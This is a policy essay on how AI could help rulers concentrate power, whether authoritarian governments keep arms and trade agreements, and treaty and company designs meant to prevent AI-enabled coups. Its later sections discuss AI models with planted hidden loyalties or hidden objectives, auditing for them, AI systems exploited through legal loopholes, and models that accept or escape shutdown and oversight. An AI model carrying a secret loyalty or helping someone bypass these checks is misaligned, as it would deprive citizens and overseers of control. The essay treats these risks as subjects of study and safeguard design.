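The best evidence that AI replaces any of these people comes from police recruitment. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrol work. This modestly reduces the number of people a local government depends on. But Xu found that spending on police and courts rose with surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with the state becoming less dependent on them.

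Lavender may be closer to the stronger claim, even though humans approved its targets. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly checking that the target was male. They could still have refused, and other people had to carry out the strikes. But a person who approves recommendations at that speed is unlikely to notice an unlawful one. Human cooperation could therefore lose much of its value as a safeguard well before machines replace the people involved.

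The Chinese studies also concern ordinary citizens and local protests, but many dictators are overthrown by their own generals and ministers. Xu suggests that a ruler who can prevent mass protests will rely less on the army and so face a lower risk of a military coup, but leaves this for future research. None of this work examines what happens when a large part of the security forces refuses to obey, which is when a ruler would most need AI to take their place.

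All the statistical evidence also predates ChatGPT, because the data on protests, arrests and exports end between 2017 and 2021. Current AI agents could take over some of the desk work that facial recognition created, so the data may understate what a government could now do. But the data cannot show that a government could manage without the officers who make the arrests.

The governments in these studies repressed people using cameras, databases, facial recognition and sometimes very simple rules. None of these tools requires a frontier model, so limits on frontier AI could help only against the more extreme outcome, in which a government can rule without human cooperation.

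## Evidence on whether authoritarian governments keep agreements

No government has signed a binding limit on frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from older agreements about weapons, alliances, trade and international organisations. Autocracies account for most of the known secret cheating on major arms treaties, but democracies have openly left agreements at least as readily.

### Why a leader might keep a promise

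In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known reason to believe elected leaders' commitments. Leaders who make a public commitment and then back down look dishonest or incompetent, and voters can remove them. The risk of these "audience costs" makes the commitment more believable abroad. Fearon was writing about threats in international crises, but other researchers have applied the idea to treaties.

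Charles Lipson argued that democracies debate treaties openly, so foreign governments can judge how firm a treaty's support is. Brett Ashley Leeds added that elected leaders find it hard to change policy quickly because other institutions have a say. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a related argument that a country's commitments to international organisations are more binding when it has several centres of power.

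Voters can punish a broken promise only if they hear about it and object to it. Voters might never learn that an American president had run a secret training project. A president who openly left an AI treaty might even gain votes if people thought China was cheating.

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that party officials or generals can also punish an autocrat who backs down, if they are able to act together and foreigners can see that they are. Soviet party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, two years after he withdrew missiles from Cuba. But insiders look after their own interests, so they might remove a leader for conceding too much in a treaty, and they might approve if a leader broke the treaty without consequences.

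Personalist rulers leave few people in a position to stop them from breaking a treaty. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) describes how these rulers spy on colleagues, set up rival armed forces, and give important jobs to relatives or to people too obscure to threaten them. Some also involve their officials in atrocities so that the officials would fall with the regime.

### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

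Most earlier studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks thought these studies had missed a difference by treating all autocracies alike. They measured personalism with questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the party's top committee merely approved the leader's decisions. By this measure, China was personalist under Mao Zedong but not under Jiang Zemin, so a country can become or stop being personalist under the same ruling party.

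The data cover 1946 to 2009 and use two lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of the years they held power, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. The gap was larger after Way and Weeks adjusted for differences in neighbours, military resources and wealth. The odds that a personalist regime was pursuing nuclear weapons were then about five or six times as high as for other regimes.

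Way and Weeks also ran a test that looked only at when nuclear weapons programmes began, because personalist regimes might spend more years on them simply by being slow to build a bomb. In the simplest version of this test, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start a programme in a given year. That estimate is uncertain because the two lists of programmes contain only 17 and 15 starts.

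Way and Weeks think personalist rulers want nuclear weapons partly to protect themselves and their countries from foreign intervention. A strong army would also deter an invader, but its generals might overthrow the ruler. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he restricted communication between his senior officers. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who have no troops. Advanced AI might appeal to such rulers for the same reason.

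These findings are about which governments seek nuclear weapons, not which ones break agreements. Some of the governments had not signed any treaty against nuclear weapons when they began seeking them, and several democracies, including the United States, Britain and France, built them too. The results also don't show that party-run autocracies are more likely than democracies to seek nuclear weapons.

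Way and Weeks cite research which found that sanctions destabilise personalist dictators more than party or military regimes, possibly because these dictators need foreign income to pay their supporters. An agreement with penalties that cut off that income might therefore deter violations by a ruler whom no court or party could restrain.

### Whether treaties restrain governments or attract the willing

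Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections. Nearly every country has joined, and only North Korea has left. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

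The treaty may have influenced governments less than this record suggests, because governments mostly sign treaties they already intend to follow. In an invented example, 80 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 do. All 80 join a treaty, along with four of the 20. If half of the interested countries in each group start a weapons programme regardless of the treaty, two of the 84 members will do so, compared with eight of the 16 non-members. Non-members would then be about 20 times as likely as members to start a programme, even though the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour.

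CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why historical data cannot easily show whether the treaty restrained its members. Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspections then held them back. Still others have new leaders who regret the treaty they inherited but cannot expel inspectors without revealing their plans. All of them have a reason to claim they never wanted the weapons, so these cases are hard to tell apart.

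In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the motives that lead countries to join it. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared similar countries inside and outside it. According to CSIS, they put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. They could not measure every motive, especially a secret desire for nuclear weapons, but an unmeasured factor would need a quite large effect to reverse the result. The wider literature is less clear. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked membership with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link.

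The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the NPT's inspections, has formally found six countries in breach of the inspection rules: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were autocracies when they broke the rules, and one man dominated the government in at least four of them. Romania's breach dated from the dictatorship of Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the government that followed him reported it.

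The list may slightly understate violations by democracies. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, and the board expressed concern without declaring a breach. But these experiments were far smaller than the programmes in Iraq or Libya. This record is stronger evidence than the NPT statistics that autocracies might cheat in secret, because it concerns governments that had already promised not to cheat.

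### Which governments leave international organisations

Democracies show no similar advantage in staying in agreements. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. Governments were more likely to leave when their aims had diverged from those of other members or when their power was declining. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict exits. About 90% of threats to leave were not carried out, and about half of the countries that left later returned.

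Some data suggest that democracies are more likely than autocracies to leave international organisations. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) covers 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. In a typical year, a member had roughly a one in 860 chance of leaving a given organisation. The paper's main estimate implies that the odds of leaving were about three times as high for the most democratic states as for the most autocratic ones, though with a wide margin of error.

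They also found that members were more than twice as likely to leave if a majority could impose decisions on them, and that this effect was much stronger in democracies. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild attribute this to audience costs, which here work against cooperation. Voters punish an elected government for accepting an unpopular foreign decision, while an autocrat can ignore the complaints. If they are right, the United States might be more likely than China to leave an AI treaty whose council could overrule its members.

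Other researchers disagree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between an organisation's authority and exits from it. Fairley and colleagues studied memberships from 1816 to 2023 to see whether departures were related to a country becoming more or less democratic from one year to the next. They found no clear pattern except in the early 1900s, when countries that were becoming more democratic left more often.

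The closest available test of whether democratic backsliding makes countries leave their agreements gives little sign that it does. The test is weak because exits are rare, most yearly changes in democracy are small, and leaving a minor commodity organization counts as much as leaving a military alliance. Backsliding governments might also stay and ignore the rules, which membership data would not show.

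An AI agreement would be unusually vulnerable to a single member leaving. When an economically or politically powerful state leaves an international organisation, others become more likely to follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. An organisation is also more likely to collapse when a founding member leaves. The United States and China would be the founders of the MIRI draft treaty and its two most powerful members, so it would probably not survive if either left.

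### What happens when a new leader takes over

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to end a military alliance when a new leader relied on different groups of supporters from the previous one. They distinguished these changes from ordinary successions. The finding bears on whether regular elections make democracies unreliable by replacing the people who made a commitment. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) apply the same reasoning to foreign policy in general.

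Similarly, an autocracy's trade with other countries tends to fall when its leader changes, while a democracy's stays fairly steady. One explanation, from selectorate theory, is that a new leader who needs only a few supporters can change policy to suit them, while one who needs millions still has to serve many of the same interests as the previous leader.

The risk that a country leaves an agreement depends on both how often its leaders change and how likely each new leader is to leave. Suppose that a leader with different supporters takes over a democracy every eight years and an autocracy every 20, and that each such leader has a 10% chance of leaving in the democracy and a 40% chance in the autocracy (these numbers are invented). Over 40 years, the democracy has a 41% chance of leaving and the autocracy a 64% chance. If each new democratic leader had a 20% chance of leaving, the democracy's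 chance would rise to 67%. A democracy is therefore more likely to stay in an agreement only if its lower risk at each change of leader outweighs its more frequent changes.

The alliance evidence has its own selection problem. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argue that long-lasting alliances do not prove that democracies are reliable, because countries differ in how much they gain from formalizing a relationship. Defence pacts between democracies are also more likely to limit when members must fight, which makes the pacts easier to keep.

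Allies do not seem to treat a democracy's promise as certain either. After President Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory, Poland raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons, according to *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. Those steps might be sensible for any country near Russia, but they also suggest that the Polish government wanted more than Biden's promise.

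### Soviet cheating on germs and restraint on missiles

In 1972 the Soviet government signed a ban on biological weapons and limits on nuclear missiles. It mostly kept to the missile limits but secretly violated the biological weapons ban on a huge scale.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders responded by expanding their weapons programme. From 1974 they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

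Biopreparat is also an example of how well an autocracy can silence its own staff. The first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the network began. If 5,000 people knew the work's purpose (a guess, since many knew only their own part), they kept the secret for about 75,000 person-years. At the rate assumed earlier for an autocracy, one in 20,000 a year, about four of them would have exposed it by then. The assumed rate may therefore have been too high.

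The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but some of its later research came close to the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that American officials had built a small model germ factory and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. They called the work defensive. The report supports the theory that a free press exposes secret projects, although this project was far smaller than Biopreparat. Two months before the report, the US government had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention.

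The nuclear limits of 1972 were much easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. American satellites also detected the clearest Soviet breach, a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and the government agreed to tear the radar down. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

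The Soviet government was party to both kinds of treaty in the same years, so its regime type cannot explain the difference in compliance. Verification is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. The nuclear agreements preserved a balance of power that both governments wanted, and left each side with enough missiles to destroy the other. The Soviet military also doubted that the United States had really given up biological weapons, and there were no inspections to reassure it.

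Russia's later record fits this account. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, and Russia later developed a cruise missile that the US government considered a violation. By then President Vladimir Putin had concentrated power in his own hands, which may also have contributed. The United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019.

A ban on AI research would be the part of a treaty most vulnerable to cheating like Biopreparat's, because a government could hide the research among ordinary civilian projects.

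### China's record in arms control and trade

China has signed few agreements that would force it to give up a weapon it wants. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five countries that may keep nuclear weapons, and no treaty limits the size of its arsenal. It also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared former production sites and accepts inspections. This record is respectable, but it provides little evidence of how the government would treat an agreement that made it give up AI capabilities it wants.

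In the 1990s, Chinese companies sold missile and nuclear technology to countries such as Pakistan while their government promised restraint. China's record improved after American sanctions and diplomatic pressure, and it introduced detailed export controls. The Communist Party was in power throughout, so changing incentives probably explain more of the improvement than regime type does.

China also signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. US officials have accused it of a secret test explosion in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. The treaty allows inspections in such disputes, but it has not entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Inspectors therefore cannot visit the Chinese test site to check the accusation.

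China's trade record is similarly mixed. After joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, it cut tariffs and rewrote many of its laws, and it has usually changed policies that the WTO ruled against. Foreign governments complain more about practices that are harder to observe, such as hidden subsidies and informal pressure on companies to hand over technology.

In a 2020 trade deal with the United States, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought less than 60% of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic disrupted trade, but the shortfall was too large for the pandemic to explain fully. The United States has also broken trade commitments, and it has blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. The body now has no judges, so a government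 that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing.

### When officials do not enforce what their government has signed

China's leaders could sign an AI treaty sincerely and still fail to enforce it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on building superintelligence. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce the ban and could stop training runs, withdraw licences, prosecute staff and dissolve companies.

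No Chinese regulator has that kind of independence. Chinese agencies can act very forcefully when the party leadership supports them, as in 2020, when they stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public. But they cannot easily act against a project the leadership wants. Under the system proposed in *A Narrow Path*, a regulator might at first overlook one training run reported as smaller than it was, and later help hide a superintelligence project.

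Local governments could also protect AI companies that bring them jobs, investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected local factories by reporting false emissions figures and disabling monitors. Enforcement improved when the national government sent in its own inspectors. The campaign shows that a dictatorship can fail to control its officials at first but impose a rule quickly once its leaders care enough.

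A company might also deceive both levels of government by training several models that each stay below the compute limit, then combining them into a more capable one. Its internal review board could approve the paperwork for each part. American companies could try this too, but they would face a greater risk of lawsuits and of staff talking to journalists.

The regulators of China's civil nuclear industry belong to ministries that the party controls, but they have technical expertise and work alongside IAEA inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise require competent regulators and let foreign inspectors check their work, which seems more realistic than requiring regulators to be politically independent. The precedent is limited because China chooses which civil nuclear sites the IAEA can inspect and keeps its military sites closed.

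The same design would help if American institutions weakened. Other countries could not rely on a US regulator to investigate a secret presidential project if its head feared dismissal by the president. Foreign inspectors with their own access could investigate without knowing whether the regulator was still independent.

### American withdrawals

American governments have repeatedly left agreements that their predecessors made. President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002. Trump left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, Biden rejoined it in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. During his first term, Trump also withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights.

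The Iran nuclear deal runs against the usual expectation that democracies keep agreements more reliably than autocracies. The United States left the deal and restored sanctions in 2018, after a change of president, while inspectors closely monitoring Iran were still reporting that it was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later.

President Barack Obama had joined the Iran deal and the Paris agreement without asking the Senate to approve them as treaties, which made it easier for Trump to leave. But the Senate had approved the missile-defence treaty by 88 votes to two, and Bush still withdrew without asking the Senate. Senate approval might show that an AI treaty had broad support, but it would not necessarily stop a later president from leaving.

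In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful are formal organisations of states that the United States belongs to. Many of the others are funds, forums or UN offices. Trump did not propose leaving the United Nations itself or the World Bank. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, and its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, takes effect on 31 December 2026.

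The United States will be leaving UNESCO for the third time. It announced its first departure in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Such returns are somewhat reassuring when an organisation does slow work on education and culture. They would be much less reassuring for an AI treaty, because a country that left for five years might have built a superintelligence before it rejoined.

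The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump declined and called for a new agreement that would include China. Putin's offer is not clear evidence of good faith, because Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections in 2023. Once the treaty expired, neither government was bound by its limits or subject to its inspections.

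Most of these American exits were lawful, and other governments knew about them. A partner that gives notice is less dangerous than one that cheats for 15 years, because the others have time to respond. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, but inspectors would still have to check that a departing country had not begun its new project before announcing its exit.

### Whether regime type, new leaders or inspections matter most

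Verification and incentives probably matter most in whether authoritarian governments keep agreements. The statistics alone cannot settle the question, because nuclear behaviour differs about as much between NPT members and non-members as it does between personalist and other regimes. The Soviet case is more informative because it allows a comparison of agreements under the same closed dictatorship. The Soviet Union mostly kept the limits that the United States could check, but secretly broke the one that nobody could check.

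Changes of leader are the next factor, mainly because they explain many of the open withdrawals from agreements. The United States was a democracy both when it joined the Iran nuclear deal and when it left, so knowing its regime type would not have helped the Iranian government predict the withdrawal that followed the 2016 election.

The broad distinction between democracy and autocracy is the least useful guide to whether a country will stay in an agreement. It is a better guide to whether a country will cheat secretly, especially where inspections are weak and the other side must rely on journalists or whistleblowers. A party-run autocracy that accepts thorough inspections could be a better partner than a democracy that refuses them. Personalist rulers are a separate concern because they seek forbidden weapons more often and have fewer people around them who could object.

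This ranking is based on treaties whose violators could still be punished. Inspections would not deter a ruler who expected to finish a superintelligence before anyone could respond, as shown in the earlier calculation of when a ruler gains by cheating. Good inspections can therefore make an AI treaty as safe as a missile treaty only if they reveal violations early enough for others to respond.

Incentives can also change while the regime, the leader and the inspectors stay the same. China still depends on foreign technology for the best AI chips, so losing access would be a serious penalty. If Chinese factories catch up, the threat of cutting off access will be a much weaker deterrent, and a treaty that relied on it could fail even if Xi were still in power and had kept every term until then.

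## Treaty and policy designs meant to prevent concentrated power

A threat to withhold chips protects other countries only while the chips are hard to replace, so several researchers have designed agreements with more than one safeguard. Some proposals are meant to stop a leader from using AI to seize power at home. Others are meant to stop a government from breaking a treaty, or a few governments from taking over the body that runs it. A safeguard against one of these risks can increase another. For example, moving most AI chips to a few guarded sites makes secret training harder, but anyone who captured those sites would control most of the chips.

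### Rules on whom AI systems obey

Companies and governments can make a coup harder without waiting for a treaty. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes writing limits into model specs, the documents that describe how a company's AI should behave and guide its training. It proposes similar limits for government contracts to buy AI. The systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or plant a secret loyalty in another model. Government systems would serve the official purpose of the agency using them, and never a party or a campaign.

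For military AI, the main rule is that nobody should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup alone. Orders could pass through ordinary officers, each in charge of a few machines, or a large group of weapons could require approval from several officials before acting, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

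The number of weapons per commander would have to be small, because a few dozen soldiers or fewer can be enough for a coup. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Armed forces should also buy from several suppliers, so that one supplier's hidden loyalty cannot affect every weapon. Those suppliers would need to use AI models from different companies, because three drone manufacturers would offer little protection if they all designed their drones with the same company's AI.

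Another safeguard is to share access to AI systems. If a president's staff have an AI that excels at political strategy, legislators from all the main parties, auditors and company employees should have an equally good one. Davidson and colleagues would share such systems with the public where possible. They would give hacking tools first to the people who defend important networks, and keep weapons design secret but have several government bodies oversee it.

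Telling an AI system to obey the law leaves open who interprets the law. A president with the best AI could use it to search for a legal argument that the army's AI systems would accept, even if no human officer would take it seriously. If the systems followed the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that person would gain enormous power. If they always deferred to a committee or a court, its members could stage a coup themselves. If they relied on their own reading of the law, someone might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution, but recommend testing the systems on a huge number of difficult cases, including absurd ones.

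### Audits for hidden loyalties

A model could pass all those tests and still secretly serve one person, so auditors would search for hidden loyalties in the model's inner workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

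Companies can also make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. They could have separate teams write the rules, prepare the training data and train the model, so that a plotter would need accomplices. After training, they could calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and keep copies of the code in several places. Foreign inspectors might use these fingerprints to check which model a ministry was running without seeing the ministry's work. A matching fingerprint would show only that nobody had changed the model since training, so auditors would still have to establish that training hadn't given it a hidden loyalty.

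Using several auditors helps if they work independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each audit has a 60% chance of finding a hidden loyalty. At least one of three audits with unrelated methods would then find it about 94% of the time. But if all three used the same AI system to search the code, and that system shared the loyalty, they might never find it. This is most likely if one AI project is far ahead of the rest.

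### What OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse

The two companies have already written some rules of this kind. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI rewrote much of it in October 2026, and said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The red lines stayed the same, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

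Some of these principles are promises about OpenAI's own conduct. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says, for example, that the company will never use hidden instructions to make its models deliberately less objective. That would rule out one simple form of secret loyalty, but only in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. It would not cover a system that another organisation built for an army using OpenAI's models.

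Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes a short list of things Claude must never do, one of which is helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Such seizures have always needed the help of many people, and the document asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the order comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, remain subject to elections and courts, and act openly. A president who cancelled an election would fail the first two tests. However, the constitution covers only Claude models for general access, and Anthropic also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

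OpenAI is more wary of letting models use the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, because the company would then be judging moral questions on a vast scale. The concern is reasonable, since a model that refused whatever its makers disliked would give them political power. But a narrow rule against helping anyone escape the checks imposed by elections and courts requires much less moral judgement than a general instruction to do good.

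Both companies also want their models to accept correction. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec requires OpenAI's models to support oversight and shutdown, and to report signs that someone has compromised that oversight. This protects people from a model with bad goals, but it also means that anyone who took control of a company's training could remove the refusals.

In its April principles, OpenAI also opposes the concentration of power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Its June policy agenda lists "democratization" first among its principles (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI is itself one of those few companies, and these statements of intent give outsiders no power to enforce them.

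### Who would enforce the rules against a government

Davidson and colleagues hope contracts will help because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of that protection, since a government can exclude a company that refuses its demands and buy from a more compliant one. Congress could close that gap by setting minimum terms for every military AI contract.

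Davidson and colleagues propose giving legislators from all major parties the information they need to act, including what the most capable AI systems can do, who uses them and how much compute each user gets. They also suggest that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Who receives these alerts would matter more than the technology. An alert to an inspector whom the president can dismiss may achieve nothing, and few armies would let their systems alert a foreign government. Sending the alerts to a bipartisan committee and a court might be a workable compromise.

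A president who already controlled the legislature could remove all these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove some of them, but argue that many people who might seize power would try only if they already had the means. Dismantling a safeguard also takes time and may alert others. They add that powerful people share an interest in such rules while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That interest weakens once one leader is clearly ahead, so these rules, like a treaty, are easiest to adopt early.

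If domestic enforcement fails, only foreign governments are left to respond, and they would have good reason to care. The forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI.

### Inspectors who decide which countries get chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield bases his treaty design on the rules for nuclear energy. Companies would report large training runs to national regulators in advance, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test the models before release. An International AI Agency would check that each country enforced these rules. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without the agency's approval could not import advanced chips.

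This design makes access to chips a reward for accepting inspection, whereas existing export controls mainly deny chips to rivals. Belfield thinks AI may suit such an arrangement better than nuclear technology. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The extra scrutiny would start at training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban them. Companies could keep building more powerful models under supervision. Governments would find this easier to sign than a ban, but it would leave a future ruler with more capable systems.

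Belfield describes a proposal to detect unreported training runs by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer could mean that the chip was busy with such a run. Inspectors would learn nothing about the content of the chip's work, which would ease fears of spying but leave them unable to tell whether a chip was being used to design medicines or track dissidents.

Withholding chips would also work less well against the United States than against a country that depends on American technology. Taiwan could stop making chips for American companies, but chips already installed would keep running. Suppose the United States had four times as much compute as China and both totals doubled every year. If a cut-off froze the American total, China would catch up in two years. American allies who feared both governments might therefore hesitate to impose one.

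Belfield acknowledges that the plan, like the MIRI draft, would weaken if frontier models stopped needing enormous amounts of compute in one place.

### A project run by the United States and its allies

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. The project would begin as a pilot, grow if it went well and eventually absorb its members' other frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield expects a joint project to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single country.

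The project would reduce the risk of a coup mainly by including foreign partners. British or Japanese engineers might notice if an American president's staff began giving the models private instructions, and the president would find it harder to fire them than American engineers. But the partners would have little power if all the data centres were in the United States, because soldiers could seize the buildings and the trained models within hours.

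The Quebec Agreement of 1943 shows that the country that controls production of a shared technology can end a partnership even when no leader has seized power there. In the agreement, which Davidson and colleagues mention as a model for sharing decisions between countries, the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without Britain's consent. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain gave up its right of consent two years later.

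Allies could protect themselves better by putting some data centres on their own territory and splitting the keys needed to run each model, so that no government could use it alone. A public treaty approved by each legislature would be harder to forget than a secret wartime agreement. Davidson and colleagues would rather avoid a single project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. They want courts and legislators to oversee any such project, and several organisations to sell access to its models.

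### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a great power would sabotage any rival's project to build AI that could dominate it. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and escalate, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and it relies more on threats than on promises. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive whose advertisement told Trump to win the "AI War".

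Governments could make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance on what would provoke sabotage, keeping data centres away from cities, and perhaps sharing control of off-switches. The strategy also includes tracking AI chips to keep terrorists and rogue states from getting them.

Its advantage is that it does not depend on trust. If a democratic partner became a dictatorship, the threat to its data centres would remain. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, though, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeds. Spies would therefore need to know how far the project had advanced, when AI was doing most of the research and few humans were left to recruit.

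The threat of attack also protects only against foreign domination. A ruler could use AI to replace police officers and soldiers without getting ahead of other countries, so rivals would have no reason to attack.

### Off-switches that many countries share

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that builds on *Superintelligence Strategy*, tries to cover the use of AI as well as its development. A new international organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few remote, secure sites and develop safe AI there. Member countries would use the resulting models for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor every interaction between the models and the outside world.

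A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to most of its compute. If the organisation failed to act, about 30% of members would be enough to switch off a dangerous data centre remotely, although the proposal leaves room for a higher threshold. As a last resort, a single country could attack the site.

If a treaty had 20 members and any six could vote to shut down a data centre, a ruler who wanted to keep one running would need at least 14 other governments to withhold their votes. That would be hard to arrange by bribery or threats. But any six governments could also shut down a site that was doing nothing wrong. About half of the world's countries are autocracies, so in a treaty open to everyone they would easily have the votes to shut down a democracy's data centres. Requiring 11 votes would make such abuse harder,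 but would let a ruler with nine loyal partners block a shutdown.

Of these designs, only this one would let outsiders see AI-assisted repression as it happened. For the same reason, its central organisation would be the most valuable one to capture. Its officials would know what every government and company asked its models to do, and they would control the best AI in the world. The plan limits what they may do with that AI, lets a large minority of members pause development and lets a parliament dismiss the executive. These checks are sensible, but members would have to notice an abuse before they could use them, and the officials could use their better AI to hide it.

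The organisation's structure comes from the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed two war industries under a common authority after the Second World War. France proposed it in May 1950, and it was operating by August 1952. The speed is encouraging, but all six founders were democracies under American military protection. China and the United States would each give a rival much more power than those founders did.

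### Proposals to keep the international body independent

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a less centralised institution, an international network of laboratories to research safe AI and defences. He feared that people would build or lose control of "rogue AIs" that could threaten democracy. Unlike in a single project, a plotter who captured one laboratory would still face the others. But the laboratories could resist only if they had models of similar strength and were free to refuse orders from their host governments.

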